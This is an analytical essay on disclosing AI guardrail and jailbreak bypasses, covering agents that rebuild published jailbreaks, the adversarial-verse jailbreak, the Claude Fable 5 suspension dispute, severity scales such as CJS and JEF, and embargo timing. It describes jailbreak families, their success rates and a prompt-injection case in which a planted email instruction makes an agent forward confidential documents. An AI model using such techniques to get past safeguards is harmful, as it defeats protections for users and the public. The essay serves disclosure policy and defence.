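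Other 2025 results were less impressive. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the three best of 20 agents on 80 vulnerabilities. The agents handled simple library flaws well but consistently failed on services with several components and a login, and they did poorly when information was missing.

By 2026, models could write much more difficult exploits. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits for eight. It also built eight complete attacks that took full control of Windows, working from 21 patches to the core of the system without its source code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each before users had received the update. Exploits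 for other targets cost less. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), a team of agents running the same model produced 8.64 successful exploits per $1,000 on a benchmark, or about $116 each.

A patch reveals more than an advisory because it shows which lines of code changed, but an attacker may need neither. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer who found that agents could locate a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch existed. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that even the least detailed announcement can put software at risk.

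None of these experiments measured guardrail bypasses, but their failures suggest one reason a bypass may be easier to rebuild than a software exploit, which is that someone attacking a hosted filter has nothing to install. Of the 841 vulnerabilities that Ullah and colleagues tried, *FORGE* counts 110 that failed during setup and 198 that ran out of time or money, often while the agents were still trying to install the software.

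### Rebuilding jailbreaks from research papers

Two 2026 studies address the question more directly, though both tested models' own safeguards. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. Each jailbreak took 28 minutes on average. The rebuilt versions' success rates differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and some were higher.

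For eight of the 30, the agents had only the paper and no usable code from its authors. The original versions had succeeded 90% of the time on average and the rebuilt ones succeeded 86% of the time, so keeping the code private had made little difference.

Having the original code mattered more for some complicated attacks. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt five jailbreaks from the papers alone, the average success rate was 66.5%, compared with 86.3% when they also had the code. Without the code, the success rate fell by only about five percentage points for two of the simpler attacks, but by 49 for one that needed a lot of supporting code. Withholding the code therefore protects very little when a bypass is simple, but may protect a good deal when it is elaborate.

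Even the paper alone provides a lot of information, since jailbreak papers often print the wording of their prompts, and the planning agent copied that wording exactly. In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller amounts of text. They gave a language model different parts of each of nine papers and had it write attacks on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, using 20 harmful requests per paper.

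| Text supplied from each paper | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One paragraph of background | 32% |
| The first 24,000 characters | 33% |
| The first substantial paragraph on the method | 35% |
| A method paragraph chosen for its content | 43% |
| A structured summary of excerpts from the whole paper | 54% |
| Excerpts from the beginning, middle and end | 61% |

More detail raised the success rate, and a summary worked nearly as well as the excerpts. Surprisingly, a paragraph of background alone was enough for 32%. The model that wrote the attacks may have already known these techniques, or GPT-4o may have been weak enough for almost any disguise to work. Wu and colleagues didn't test the model without any text, so their results don't show how much of the success came from the description and how much from the model. They also note that the success rate doesn't measure how faithfully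 the model rebuilt each method. With only nine papers, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

An attacker who has the full method may still fail against a stronger target. Wu and colleagues also rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and tried them on newer models. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31% on GPT-5.5 and 11% on Claude Opus 4.8. Publishing the same method could therefore put one vendor's users in much more danger than another's.

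Neither study put a separately supplied guardrail in front of the model, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often people can rebuild a guardrail bypass from a description. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty by giving separate groups different levels of detail about a bypass that the vendor has already fixed, then counting how many attempts each group needs to get past the guardrail's old version.

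### The poems that researchers kept back

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that harmful requests written as verse got past the safeguards of many models. Across the 25 models they tested, the poems they wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average. They published the technique and the results but withheld the poems.

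The technique spread even though its inventors had withheld their prompts. The paper's title names the type of attack, and news outlets soon wrote about it. In December, Queiroz (2025) applied the method in Portuguese in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, citing a description in *The Guardian* of a jailbreak open to anyone who could write simple verse. By November 2026, less than a year later, Wu and colleagues had turned 30 papers, including Queiroz's, into reusable attack packages for an automated tool.

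Withholding the poems did achieve something. Bisconti and colleagues also had a model convert ordinary harmful requests into verse, and those versions succeeded about 43% of the time. The hand-written poems were better, so keeping them private denied attackers the strongest examples. But 43% is more than enough for someone who can try again after a failure. (The researchers already knew what a successful poem looked like, so an outsider's first conversions might do somewhat worse.)

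Nobody has shown whether keeping the poems private prevented any misuse. Withholding probably works better for a bypass that is hard to describe. Mindgard left the methods out of its 2024 notices about Microsoft's guardrails and published them in 2025, but it is unknown whether anyone rebuilt the bypasses in between.

### The case for publishing more

Telling customers only that a product has a bypass is nearly useless, because every competing product probably has one too, as Swanda and colleagues concede. A customer choosing between two filters needs to know which kinds of attack get through, how often, and at what settings. Without that information, the customer may switch to a filter with the same weakness or pay for a second one that doesn't help.

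Vague claims are also hard to check. A finder who sells security testing can exaggerate, and a vendor can dismiss a serious report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings, though FAR.AI tests many of their models before release. Nobody else can settle the disagreement when only the finder and the vendor have seen the inputs.

Secrecy doesn't stop attackers who have already found the technique themselves or learned it from others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, and attribute this partly to reporting channels that are hard to find. A finder who withholds a technique already circulating there mainly keeps it from customers who haven't seen the posts.

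Anthropic points out that the security profession has long considered responsible disclosure a net benefit, because knowing what to fix helps defenders more than the same report helps attackers. That judgment depends on defenders being able to act. A company that learns of the PDF bug can install the update. When a hosted filter has a bypass, the filter's customers can't retrain it, but they can lower a threshold, add another check or remove a dangerous feature. A description of the harm and the family of technique is usually enough for them to choose among these, and the working input would let them test whether the change helped.

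A finder can answer some of the objections to secrecy without publishing the input that bypasses the filter. They could state the version and settings tested, the number of attempts, the share that got through and the share of similar harmless requests that the filter blocked. An independent tester could receive the inputs privately and confirm the figures. Customers could then compare the figures, and attackers would learn little about how to write the attack.

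The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would similarly allow a general description to be published but keep the full prompts private. Withholding the prompts would provide a good deal of protection when an attack depends on complicated supporting code. For an attack like the verse jailbreak, the general description contains most of the method, so nearly all the protection has to come from the fix.

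## How should the severity of a bypass be judged?

How much a finder should publish and how quickly a vendor should act both depend on how much harm the bypass could do. For an ordinary software flaw, people start from its CVSS score. AI companies had no such agreed scale in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government came to opposite conclusions about how dangerous one jailbreak was.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

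The dispute was over a way Amazon researchers had found to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which were Anthropic's own rather than a separately supplied guardrail. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, two days after the model's release, to share a report on the jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

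The export control directive issued on Friday evening kept Fable 5 offline until 1 July. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and a less restricted related model, Mythos 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. The flaws found this way were few, simple and already known. Anthropic later tested eight weaker models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could also write the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it doesn't report that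 the government researchers who tested Fable 5's safeguards repeated the comparison.

Amazon and the government have said much less. Amazon's spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the directive, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and that the government's evidence was only verbal. CNAS quotes the administration as attributing the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", which describes the source's credibility but not the danger. An unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

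An official also told Axios that the government didn't consider other models a national security threat, because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This suggests that officials were judging what the model could do if its safeguards failed more widely, while Anthropic was judging what this technique got it to do, so both judgments could be correct.

The closest thing to an outside opinion came from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who read Amazon's report and thought the government had overreacted. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, although it had given her the report.

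### How CJS works

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive security work. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
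| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | It adds nothing | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
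| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can be simple to run and still offer an experienced attacker nothing. Capability gain is also lower if only some of the answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out.

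Writing the four scores as G, B, W and D, the assessor adds them,

S = G + B + W + D,

and converts the total to one of five bands: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). If G is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however easy or well known it is. Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by about the same amount, because the scores then work like logarithms. But adding them also lets a high score on one axis make up for low scores on others. For example, one jailbreak could give experts a powerful new ability but be hard to use and still confidential, with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0. Another could give a small advantage but be public and easier to use, with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6 and get the same initial level. Anthropic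 doesn't explain why three points of capability should count the same as three points spread over the other axes.

An assessor can raise the level from this calculation but not lower it. The assessor can raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The level can also go up if the jailbreak can't be mitigated soon because it exploits a basic ability of the model, or if it becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

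*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples of severity ratings. Anthropic rates a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity.

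If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the capability gain from Amazon's technique was close to zero, and so was its severity. An assessor who believed the technique gave access to abilities only Mythos had would choose a much higher severity level. CJS narrows that disagreement to a question a third party could test by giving the same tasks to other models.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

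Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging component that a huge number of programs use. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model that month and getting it to find the flaw when no other tool could. That jailbreak would be severe, because it would give attackers a way into countless systems that they wouldn't otherwise have. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

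(This doesn't break the rule about the floor, which applies within one assessment. A later assessor starts again with the tools of the day.)

*Worked Examples*, a guide to scoring real vulnerabilities, lists Log4Shell's CVSS score as 10.0, the maximum. A server that still runs the vulnerable component is as easy to take over as it was in 2021. CVSS rates the flaw in that server, while CJS rates how much a jailbroken model adds to what attackers could do without it.

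This way of measuring has a drawback when several models gain the same ability. Suppose three developers, one after another, release models that can find a certain kind of flaw. A jailbreak of the first model gets a high score. Once the third is released, a jailbreak of any of them scores zero, although attackers now have three routes to the same ability. The low score is a fair reason not to withdraw any one model, since attackers would just use another, but it doesn't justify all three developers leaving their jailbreaks unfixed.

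### A filter has no capabilities of its own

Everyone in the Fable 5 dispute knew which model was involved, but a guardrail vendor may not know which models its customers have put behind its filter. The filter itself can't write an exploit or explain how to make a weapon, so if an assessor scores it alone, capability gain is zero and every bypass is CJS-0. If the assessor instead assumes that the most capable model available is behind the filter, almost any reliable bypass looks serious.

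The harm depends on the customer. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's production systems without supervision. The same jailbreak would create very different risks in the two. For a filter, the expected harm from one attempt is roughly

P(the filter misses it) × P(the model complies, given a miss) × H,

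where H is the harm if the model complies. In an invented example, a shop has set its filter loosely, so a certain bypass gets through 90% of the time. A bank uses the same filter at a stricter setting, and the bypass gets through only 10% of the time. Both models comply with half of what reaches them. If the shop's chatbot can do one unit of harm and the bank's agent, which can move money, can do a thousand, the expected harm is 0.45 units for the shop and 50 for the bank. The bank's filter works far better, but the bank has over a hundred times as much to fear from the bypass.

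CJS would probably underrate the bank's risk even if the assessor knew about the agent. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email and gets the agent to forward confidential documents gains access but no hacking expertise, so on a strict reading the capability gain is zero. CVSS handles this case better because it rates the loss of confidentiality directly. Anthropic designed CJS to rate misuse of a model's cybersecurity knowledge, so this is hardly a fault in CJS, but many customers buy prompt injection filters to prevent this kind of theft.

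CVSS also divides the work of scoring, with a base score for the flaw itself and environmental metrics that customers can use to adjust that score for their own systems. A guardrail vendor could similarly publish how often a bypass gets through at each setting and which kinds of content it works for, and customers could then account for what their model can do and which data it can reach. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this step, because most never did it for CVSS. A vendor could make this step easier by rating each bypass for a few typical systems, such as a chatbot with no tools, an assistant that reads private documents and an agent that can run code.

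Some finders would also benefit. Someone who has tested only the filter can't provide the proof of impact that some vendors require, but could cite the vendor's own rating for the kind of system at risk.

A CJS level can be raised when no mitigation is near. This option would apply more often to downloaded weights than to hosted filters, because the vendor can't update every downloaded copy.

### Publication raises the score

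A jailbreak gets the lowest discoverability score while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the highest once it is public. Publishing the method after a private report can therefore raise the jailbreak's severity level. If the public notice gives the level from the private assessment, that level is out of date as soon as the notice appears.

This could make vendors slower to act on confidential reports. A vendor that handles reports in order of CJS level will fix a public jailbreak before an otherwise identical one reported in confidence, so the more careful finder waits longer. A vendor could also oppose publication by arguing that it would make the flaw more severe. That is partly true, since more attackers would know the technique, but the same argument would apply to every flaw reported in confidence.

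For many guardrail bypasses, publication would raise the discoverability score only slightly. Mitchell describes a middle step on the discoverability axis for techniques that testers could find with standard effort. Some bypasses, such as odd spacing, are so well known that they would get the full score before anyone published them. The score would rise most for a bypass that took months of specialist work to find, but how far it should rise depends on whether the notice gives the method or just the kind of harm.

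The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a separate group of metrics, called Threat (formerly Temporal), for conditions that change after someone finds a flaw, such as whether attackers have a working exploit. The base score stays the same when these conditions change. A notice about a guardrail bypass could likewise list discoverability separately, or give one severity level for before publication and another for after.

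### CVSS and 0DIN's score

More work also went into the scores in CVSS 4.0 than into those in CJS, an early draft that simply adds up four judgments. CVSS 4.0 sorts about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups, ranked from least to most severe using expert comparisons. But even a carefully built score may not be enough for deciding what to fix first. CVSS base scores leave out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to them. Resilient Cyber notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal patching requirements on CVSS and now uses a decision framework called SSVC.

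0DIN, the independent bounty programme, has a formula of its own for jailbreaks. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F).

V is the share of tested vendors whose models fail, M is the share of tested models that fail, R is the share of forbidden subjects the jailbreak works on, and F is the average quality of the harmful answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 0.8, scores 6.95.

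Unlike CJS, this formula accounts for transfer between vendors, but the score depends on which vendors the tester picks. If the tester in the example had left out the two vendors whose models resisted the bypass, V would have risen from 0.6 to 1, adding a full point to the score. The formula also does not factor in whether attackers could get the same material elsewhere. One of 0DIN's standard tests checks whether a model reproduces the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book, and the formula gives that subject the same weight as nerve agents.

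About 70% of the JEF score would carry over to guardrails, because a tester could count the vendors, filters and subjects affected without any model behind the filters. The remaining 30% depends on the quality of the answers, which a filter doesn't produce.

### Vendors that grade their own flaws

Anthropic also assessed a hacker's claim, made within days of Fable 5's launch, to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. It replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may have been right both times. A vendor can test a report more thoroughly than almost anyone else because it has the model, the classifiers and the usage records, but it also has a commercial reason to judge the report minor.

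Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished rubrics, and that one developer might consider a finding minor when another gives it top severity. Separately supplied guardrails have a similar problem. Without a shared rubric, nobody outside Microsoft and Meta can tell whether the two companies responded differently to Mindgard's and Trendyol's reports because they judged the danger differently or because they followed different rules.

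Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert to tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe. If the developer does the grading, the finder should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened, so that repeatedly underrating flaws would damage its reputation. They welcome CJS as a start and want it to include other developers and cover other catastrophic risks as well as cyber.

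An appeals process would be harder to run for guardrails because the expert would need to know what the filter protects. The typical systems suggested above would give both sides the same fixed examples to argue from.

A public rubric would still leave open who controls it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum's members would be setting the standard for their own flaws. Resilient Cyber prefers a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit that is drafting a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. (The article's author is a founding member of that project, and so are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.)

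CNAS proposes that two US government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from different developers, and judge its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly correspond to capability gain and discoverability in CJS. Depth, which has no separate axis in CJS, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent. The difference can matter, since the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges, but days to extend it to agents. Government assessors have no product to protect, but they would need a public rubric as much as vendors do. The Fable 5 suspension shows that a government can also act on evidence outsiders can't check.

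Independent testers can also measure safeguards before anyone agrees on a rubric. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These were again the developers' own safeguards, but a tester could measure the cost of bypassing a separate filter in the same way, by testing the filter without a model behind it. Customers could use that figure to compare filters, though they would still have to work out for themselves how much damage an attacker could do after getting through.

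## Do embargo periods fit bypasses?

People who agree on how serious a bypass is may still disagree about how long to keep it quiet. An embargo gives a fix time to reach users before attackers learn of the flaw. This usually works for a bug like the one in the PDF reader. An embargo helps less if attackers find the flaw themselves in the meantime, if the fix stops only some attacks, or if no fix comes.

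### How long finders usually wait

Google Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If users get a fix within that time, Project Zero waits until 30 days after the fix to publish, so that people can install it first. A vendor can get up to 14 more days if it commits to releasing the fix in that time. Since that grace period began in 2015, Project Zero has reported 1,927 flaws, of which vendors fixed 1,629 within the 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets seven days.

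Project Zero chose fixed deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors set the date. They saw many fixes take over six months and some flaws never get fixed.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses a flaw 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch exists. It is likely to publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

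Distributors of open-source operating systems, such as Debian and Red Hat, share vulnerability reports on private mailing lists. They can keep a report private for up to 14 days, though Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* recommends less than seven. The Linux kernel, the core of those systems, has a similar limit, but it starts only once a fix is finished. Under the kernel's *Security bugs* policy, a finder or an affected company can delay the fix's release by seven days, or exceptionally 14.

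When Meta finds a flaw in another organisation's product, its policy is that it may publish if the organisation doesn't respond within 21 days. If there is no fix or reasonable progress after 90 days, Meta will publish unless there are mitigating circumstances. Meta also generally refuses to sign an NDA about a flaw it has reported, so it keeps a freedom to publish that finders give up under OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes.

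The kernel developers' seven days begin when they have a fix, while Project Zero's 90 days include the time it takes to write one, which explains much of the difference. Sangfor can retrain its guardrail in a day, and Cisco needs several days to weeks, so 90 days is far longer than either company should need to respond to a single bypass.

### When does waiting pay?

A simple model shows how the length of an embargo and the quality of the fix work together. Suppose other people find the same flaw independently at an average rate of λ per day. The chance that at least one of them finds it within *W* days is

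1 − exp(−λW).

With an invented λ of 1/60, or one discovery every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one discovery during an embargo is 21% if it lasts 14 days and 78% if it lasts 90.

Now suppose the vendor releases a fix on the last day of the embargo, and the fix stops a fraction *f* of the rewordings an attacker might try. Let *L* be the harm that attackers would do if the finder published everything at once, before any fix. If nobody else has found the bypass by the end of the embargo, publishing then leads to harm of only (1 − f)L. If somebody has, assume the worst, which is that they do the full harm *L* anyway. On average, waiting therefore prevents harm of

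f × exp(−λW) × L.

Silence has a cost too, because customers who don't know about the bypass can't add another check, and vendors that nobody has told can't test their own products. If each day of silence costs *c*, waiting pays when

f × exp(−λW) × L > cW.

The table uses λ = 1/60 and sets *c* at a thousandth of *L*.

| Length of embargo | Chance that someone else finds the bypass | Harm prevented if the fix stops 90% of rewordings | Harm prevented if it stops 50% | Share of rewordings the fix must stop for waiting to pay |
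|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 80% of L | 44% of L | 1% |
| 14 days | 21% | 71% of L | 40% of L | 2% |
| 45 days | 53% | 43% of L | 24% of L | 10% |
| 90 days | 78% | 20% of L | 11% of L | 40% |

A fix that stops only half the rewordings is well worth a two-week wait but barely worth a 90-day one, which prevents 11% of *L* but does harm equal to 9% of *L*. If the fix stops nothing, no wait is worthwhile. Different values of λ and *c* would move these thresholds, but a longer embargo would still require a better fix.

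The model treats every rediscovery as an attack, although many people who find a flaw will report it. It also assumes that the finder publishes everything at the end, but a finder could do less harm by publishing less.

### The argument on oss-security

In 2026 a group of open-source maintainers argued on oss-security, a public mailing list, about whether λ had become so high that embargoes were pointless. They were discussing ordinary software flaws that people had found with the help of language models.

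Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, began it on 28 April. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a flood of such reports and a temptation to assume that anyone could easily find the same flaws. Stanley also worried that AI companies train on users' prompts, so a model might reveal one user's findings to another.

Jacob Bachmeyer also argued that maintainers should treat what a language model finds as already public, because the model will probably give a similar answer to anyone who asks a similar question. If a criminal has used the same tool, Bachmeyer argued, attacks could begin while the maintainers are still keeping the finding secret. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, had already stopped waiting and now releases fixes straight away, leaving unneeded details out of the public description. Tarreau wrote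 that embargoes "now play against security".

Others on the list had also seen duplicate reports. Clemens Lang of Red Hat reported that separate groups using language models were finding the same flaw during a single embargo. Greg KH, another kernel developer, saw duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, get more than one report.

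Bagnall didn't say how far apart the repeat reports were, and λ depends heavily on that. If a third of flaws are reported again within 90 days, λ is about 1/220, but if the same share are reported again within 14 days, it is about 1/35. Duplicate reports also leave out anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet, as an attacker would.

Embargoes were also straining the maintainers. In a second message, Stanley said that OpenStack allows embargoes of up to 90 days, but that handling so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks. Some developers were asking public AI services to help fix flaws still under embargo. Handling reports in public would let more people help.

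Several people defended embargoes. Greg Dahlman pointed out that the cost of finding a flaw varies enormously, since one person may find a flaw by running a small model on a desktop computer while a company may spend tens of thousands of dollars to find another. Dahlman also argued that language models speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, so dropping the embargo would only interrupt the people doing the slower work of fixing. Bagnall noted that models make it easier to build an attack from a published patch, which makes it more important for everyone to update at the same time. Yves-Alexis Perez objected to quiet fixes like Tarreau's, because people who build on the software may not notice that a change affects security.

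Someone posting for a company called ROI AI argued that public reports give attackers a roadmap. Bachmeyer suspected that the poster was a language model advertising a product. The poster later complained that OpenStack had published one of ROI AI's reports, and wrote that it wouldn't have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. Even if a language model wrote this, a human finder could easily feel the same way, and maintainers would then receive fewer reports under a policy of immediate publication.

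Stanley decided to keep using embargoes for now, but only where necessary. The Linux kernel developers went further in May. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposing that any security bug found by AI should count as public. The kernel policy now has such a rule because the security team has often seen several researchers find the same bug on the same day. Finders must not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, but they mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

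### How far the argument applies to bypasses

Nobody in that discussion measured how often people rediscover bypasses. Simple ones are probably rediscovered often. A finder who combines well-known tricks with a language model that writes variants should expect others to do the same. Google closed a report about one of the techniques in the Trendyol case as a duplicate, which suggests that somebody else had already found it. Other bypasses, such as a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's rebuilt classifiers, are much harder to find.

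Dahlman's point about cost suggests judging an embargo by how hard the bypass was to find. The finder knows how long the search took, what it cost and whether it needed unusual skill. If someone found the bypass in an afternoon with public techniques, a long embargo will probably achieve little. If it took weeks of specialist work, secrecy may well last long enough for a good fix.

The case for fixing flaws in public is weaker for guardrails than for the kernel. Anyone can read the kernel's code and propose a patch, so publishing a flaw brings in more people who can fix it. But only the vendor can retrain a hosted filter, so publishing a bypass before the vendor has acted gives up secrecy without speeding up the fix, unless the publicity embarrasses the vendor into moving faster. With a downloadable filter, outsiders can write new training examples or even retrain a copy, though other customers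 still have to install the retrained version.

Bagnall's worry about patches also applies differently to hosted and downloadable filters. An update to a hosted filter reveals little, because attackers never see the new weights. They may notice that some prompts have stopped working, but anyone who was using those prompts already had the bypass. With a downloadable filter, an attacker could run thousands of prompts through the old and new versions and look for those that only the new one blocks. Those prompts could help identify the technique the vendor blocked, which would still work against customers who hadn't updated.

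Embargoes are less burdensome among vendors of hosted filters, who can deploy their fixes whenever they finish them, even if they all agree to publish on the same day. By contrast, one argument for short embargoes on the operating-system lists is that vendors with a finished update would otherwise have to hold it back until the others are ready (Solar Designer, 2012, *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*).

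The kernel's rule about reproducers is harder to apply to bypasses, because keeping the original input private does little when people can write a new one from the public description. This also weakens Google Project Zero's argument that publishing at the deadline without a patch hardly helps attackers. Project Zero notes that some attackers wait for public bugs that need very little extra work, such as design flaws, and a bypass that anyone can paste into a chatbot is an extreme example of such a bug.

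### Ways to end an embargo

The finder and the vendor can agree on several rules for what happens after a report, and each rule suits some guardrails better than others.

| Rule | Hosted filter | Downloadable filter | No fix in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at a fixed deadline | Useful as a last resort, but 90 days is too long | Fair if customers get time to install the fix | Gives attackers the method while customers are still exposed |
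| Publish once the vendor has mitigated the flaw | Good, with a deadline in case the vendor stalls | Too early, because customers have yet to update | The embargo never ends |
| Wait briefly, then publish part of the detail | Good for most bypasses | Good, with the method held back while customers update | Good, and the wait can be very short |
| Warn customers early | Seldom needed if a fix takes days | Helpful, but misses customers the vendor can't identify | Essential |
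| Keep everything secret indefinitely | Hard to justify after a fix | Hard to justify, since attackers can study the weights | Leaves customers unaware of a risk they could reduce |

With a hosted filter, the finder can publish soon after the fix goes live. Before that, the vendor has to confirm that every customer has the new version, since a company such as Cisco runs several versions at once, and the finder should try new rewordings of the bypass. A deadline is still necessary, or a vendor could extend the embargo forever by never finishing the fix. Two or three weeks would cover most retraining, judging by the times Cisco and Sangfor report.

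Meta's 21-day limit for a response is a good rule for finders to borrow. A vendor that hasn't replied in three weeks may never reply, so there is little reason to keep waiting for a fix. Adversa, for example, had no answer two months after reporting its Grok attack. After 21 days without a reply, the finder can tell customers that the problem exists and withhold the method if it is dangerous.

Customers of a downloadable filter need time to install the new weights, so Project Zero's extra 30 days after a fix make sense here. Openwall's rules are a closer model for releasing only some of the details. When an embargo on its lists ends, the finder must publish enough for people outside the lists to fix the flaw, but can withhold a working exploit for up to 30 days. Openwall suggests matching the delay to the time someone else would need to write one, which might be an hour for an easily described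 bypass. The 30 days are useful only if the finder withholds both the method and the input, and announces just the product, the harm and the fixed version.

Even then, some customers will never update, so a finder who waits for all of them will never publish, while attackers keep looking for the bypass. Thirty days is a reasonable compromise, although nobody seems to have measured how quickly customers replace downloaded guardrails.

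The usual rules work poorly if the vendor can't fix the bypass. Project Zero's rule of publishing as soon as a vendor refuses to fix a flaw is based on the assumption that the flaw is harmless, which is wrong if the vendor agrees that the bypass is dangerous but doesn't know how to stop it. CERT/CC allows more time for flaws that need difficult changes. This makes sense if the changes will eventually remove the flaw, but for some bypasses the extra time may lead only to another partial fix.

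Customers can limit the harm from a bypass during an embargo if they know about it. For example, a company whose email assistant relies on a faulty prompt injection filter can stop the assistant from sending messages on its own. The company needs to know which filter is failing and what an attacker could achieve, but not the exact text that gets past it. The finder or vendor should give customers this information within days and keep the method private for longer.

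Some disclosure policies already allow users to be warned before a patch is ready. Meta's policy allows it to notify a product's users directly, or to publish limited information first and the rest later. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, but allows VulnCheck to share the details with its own customers while a patch is in development. That protects only VulnCheck's paying customers, whereas a guardrail vendor could warn everyone who has an account.

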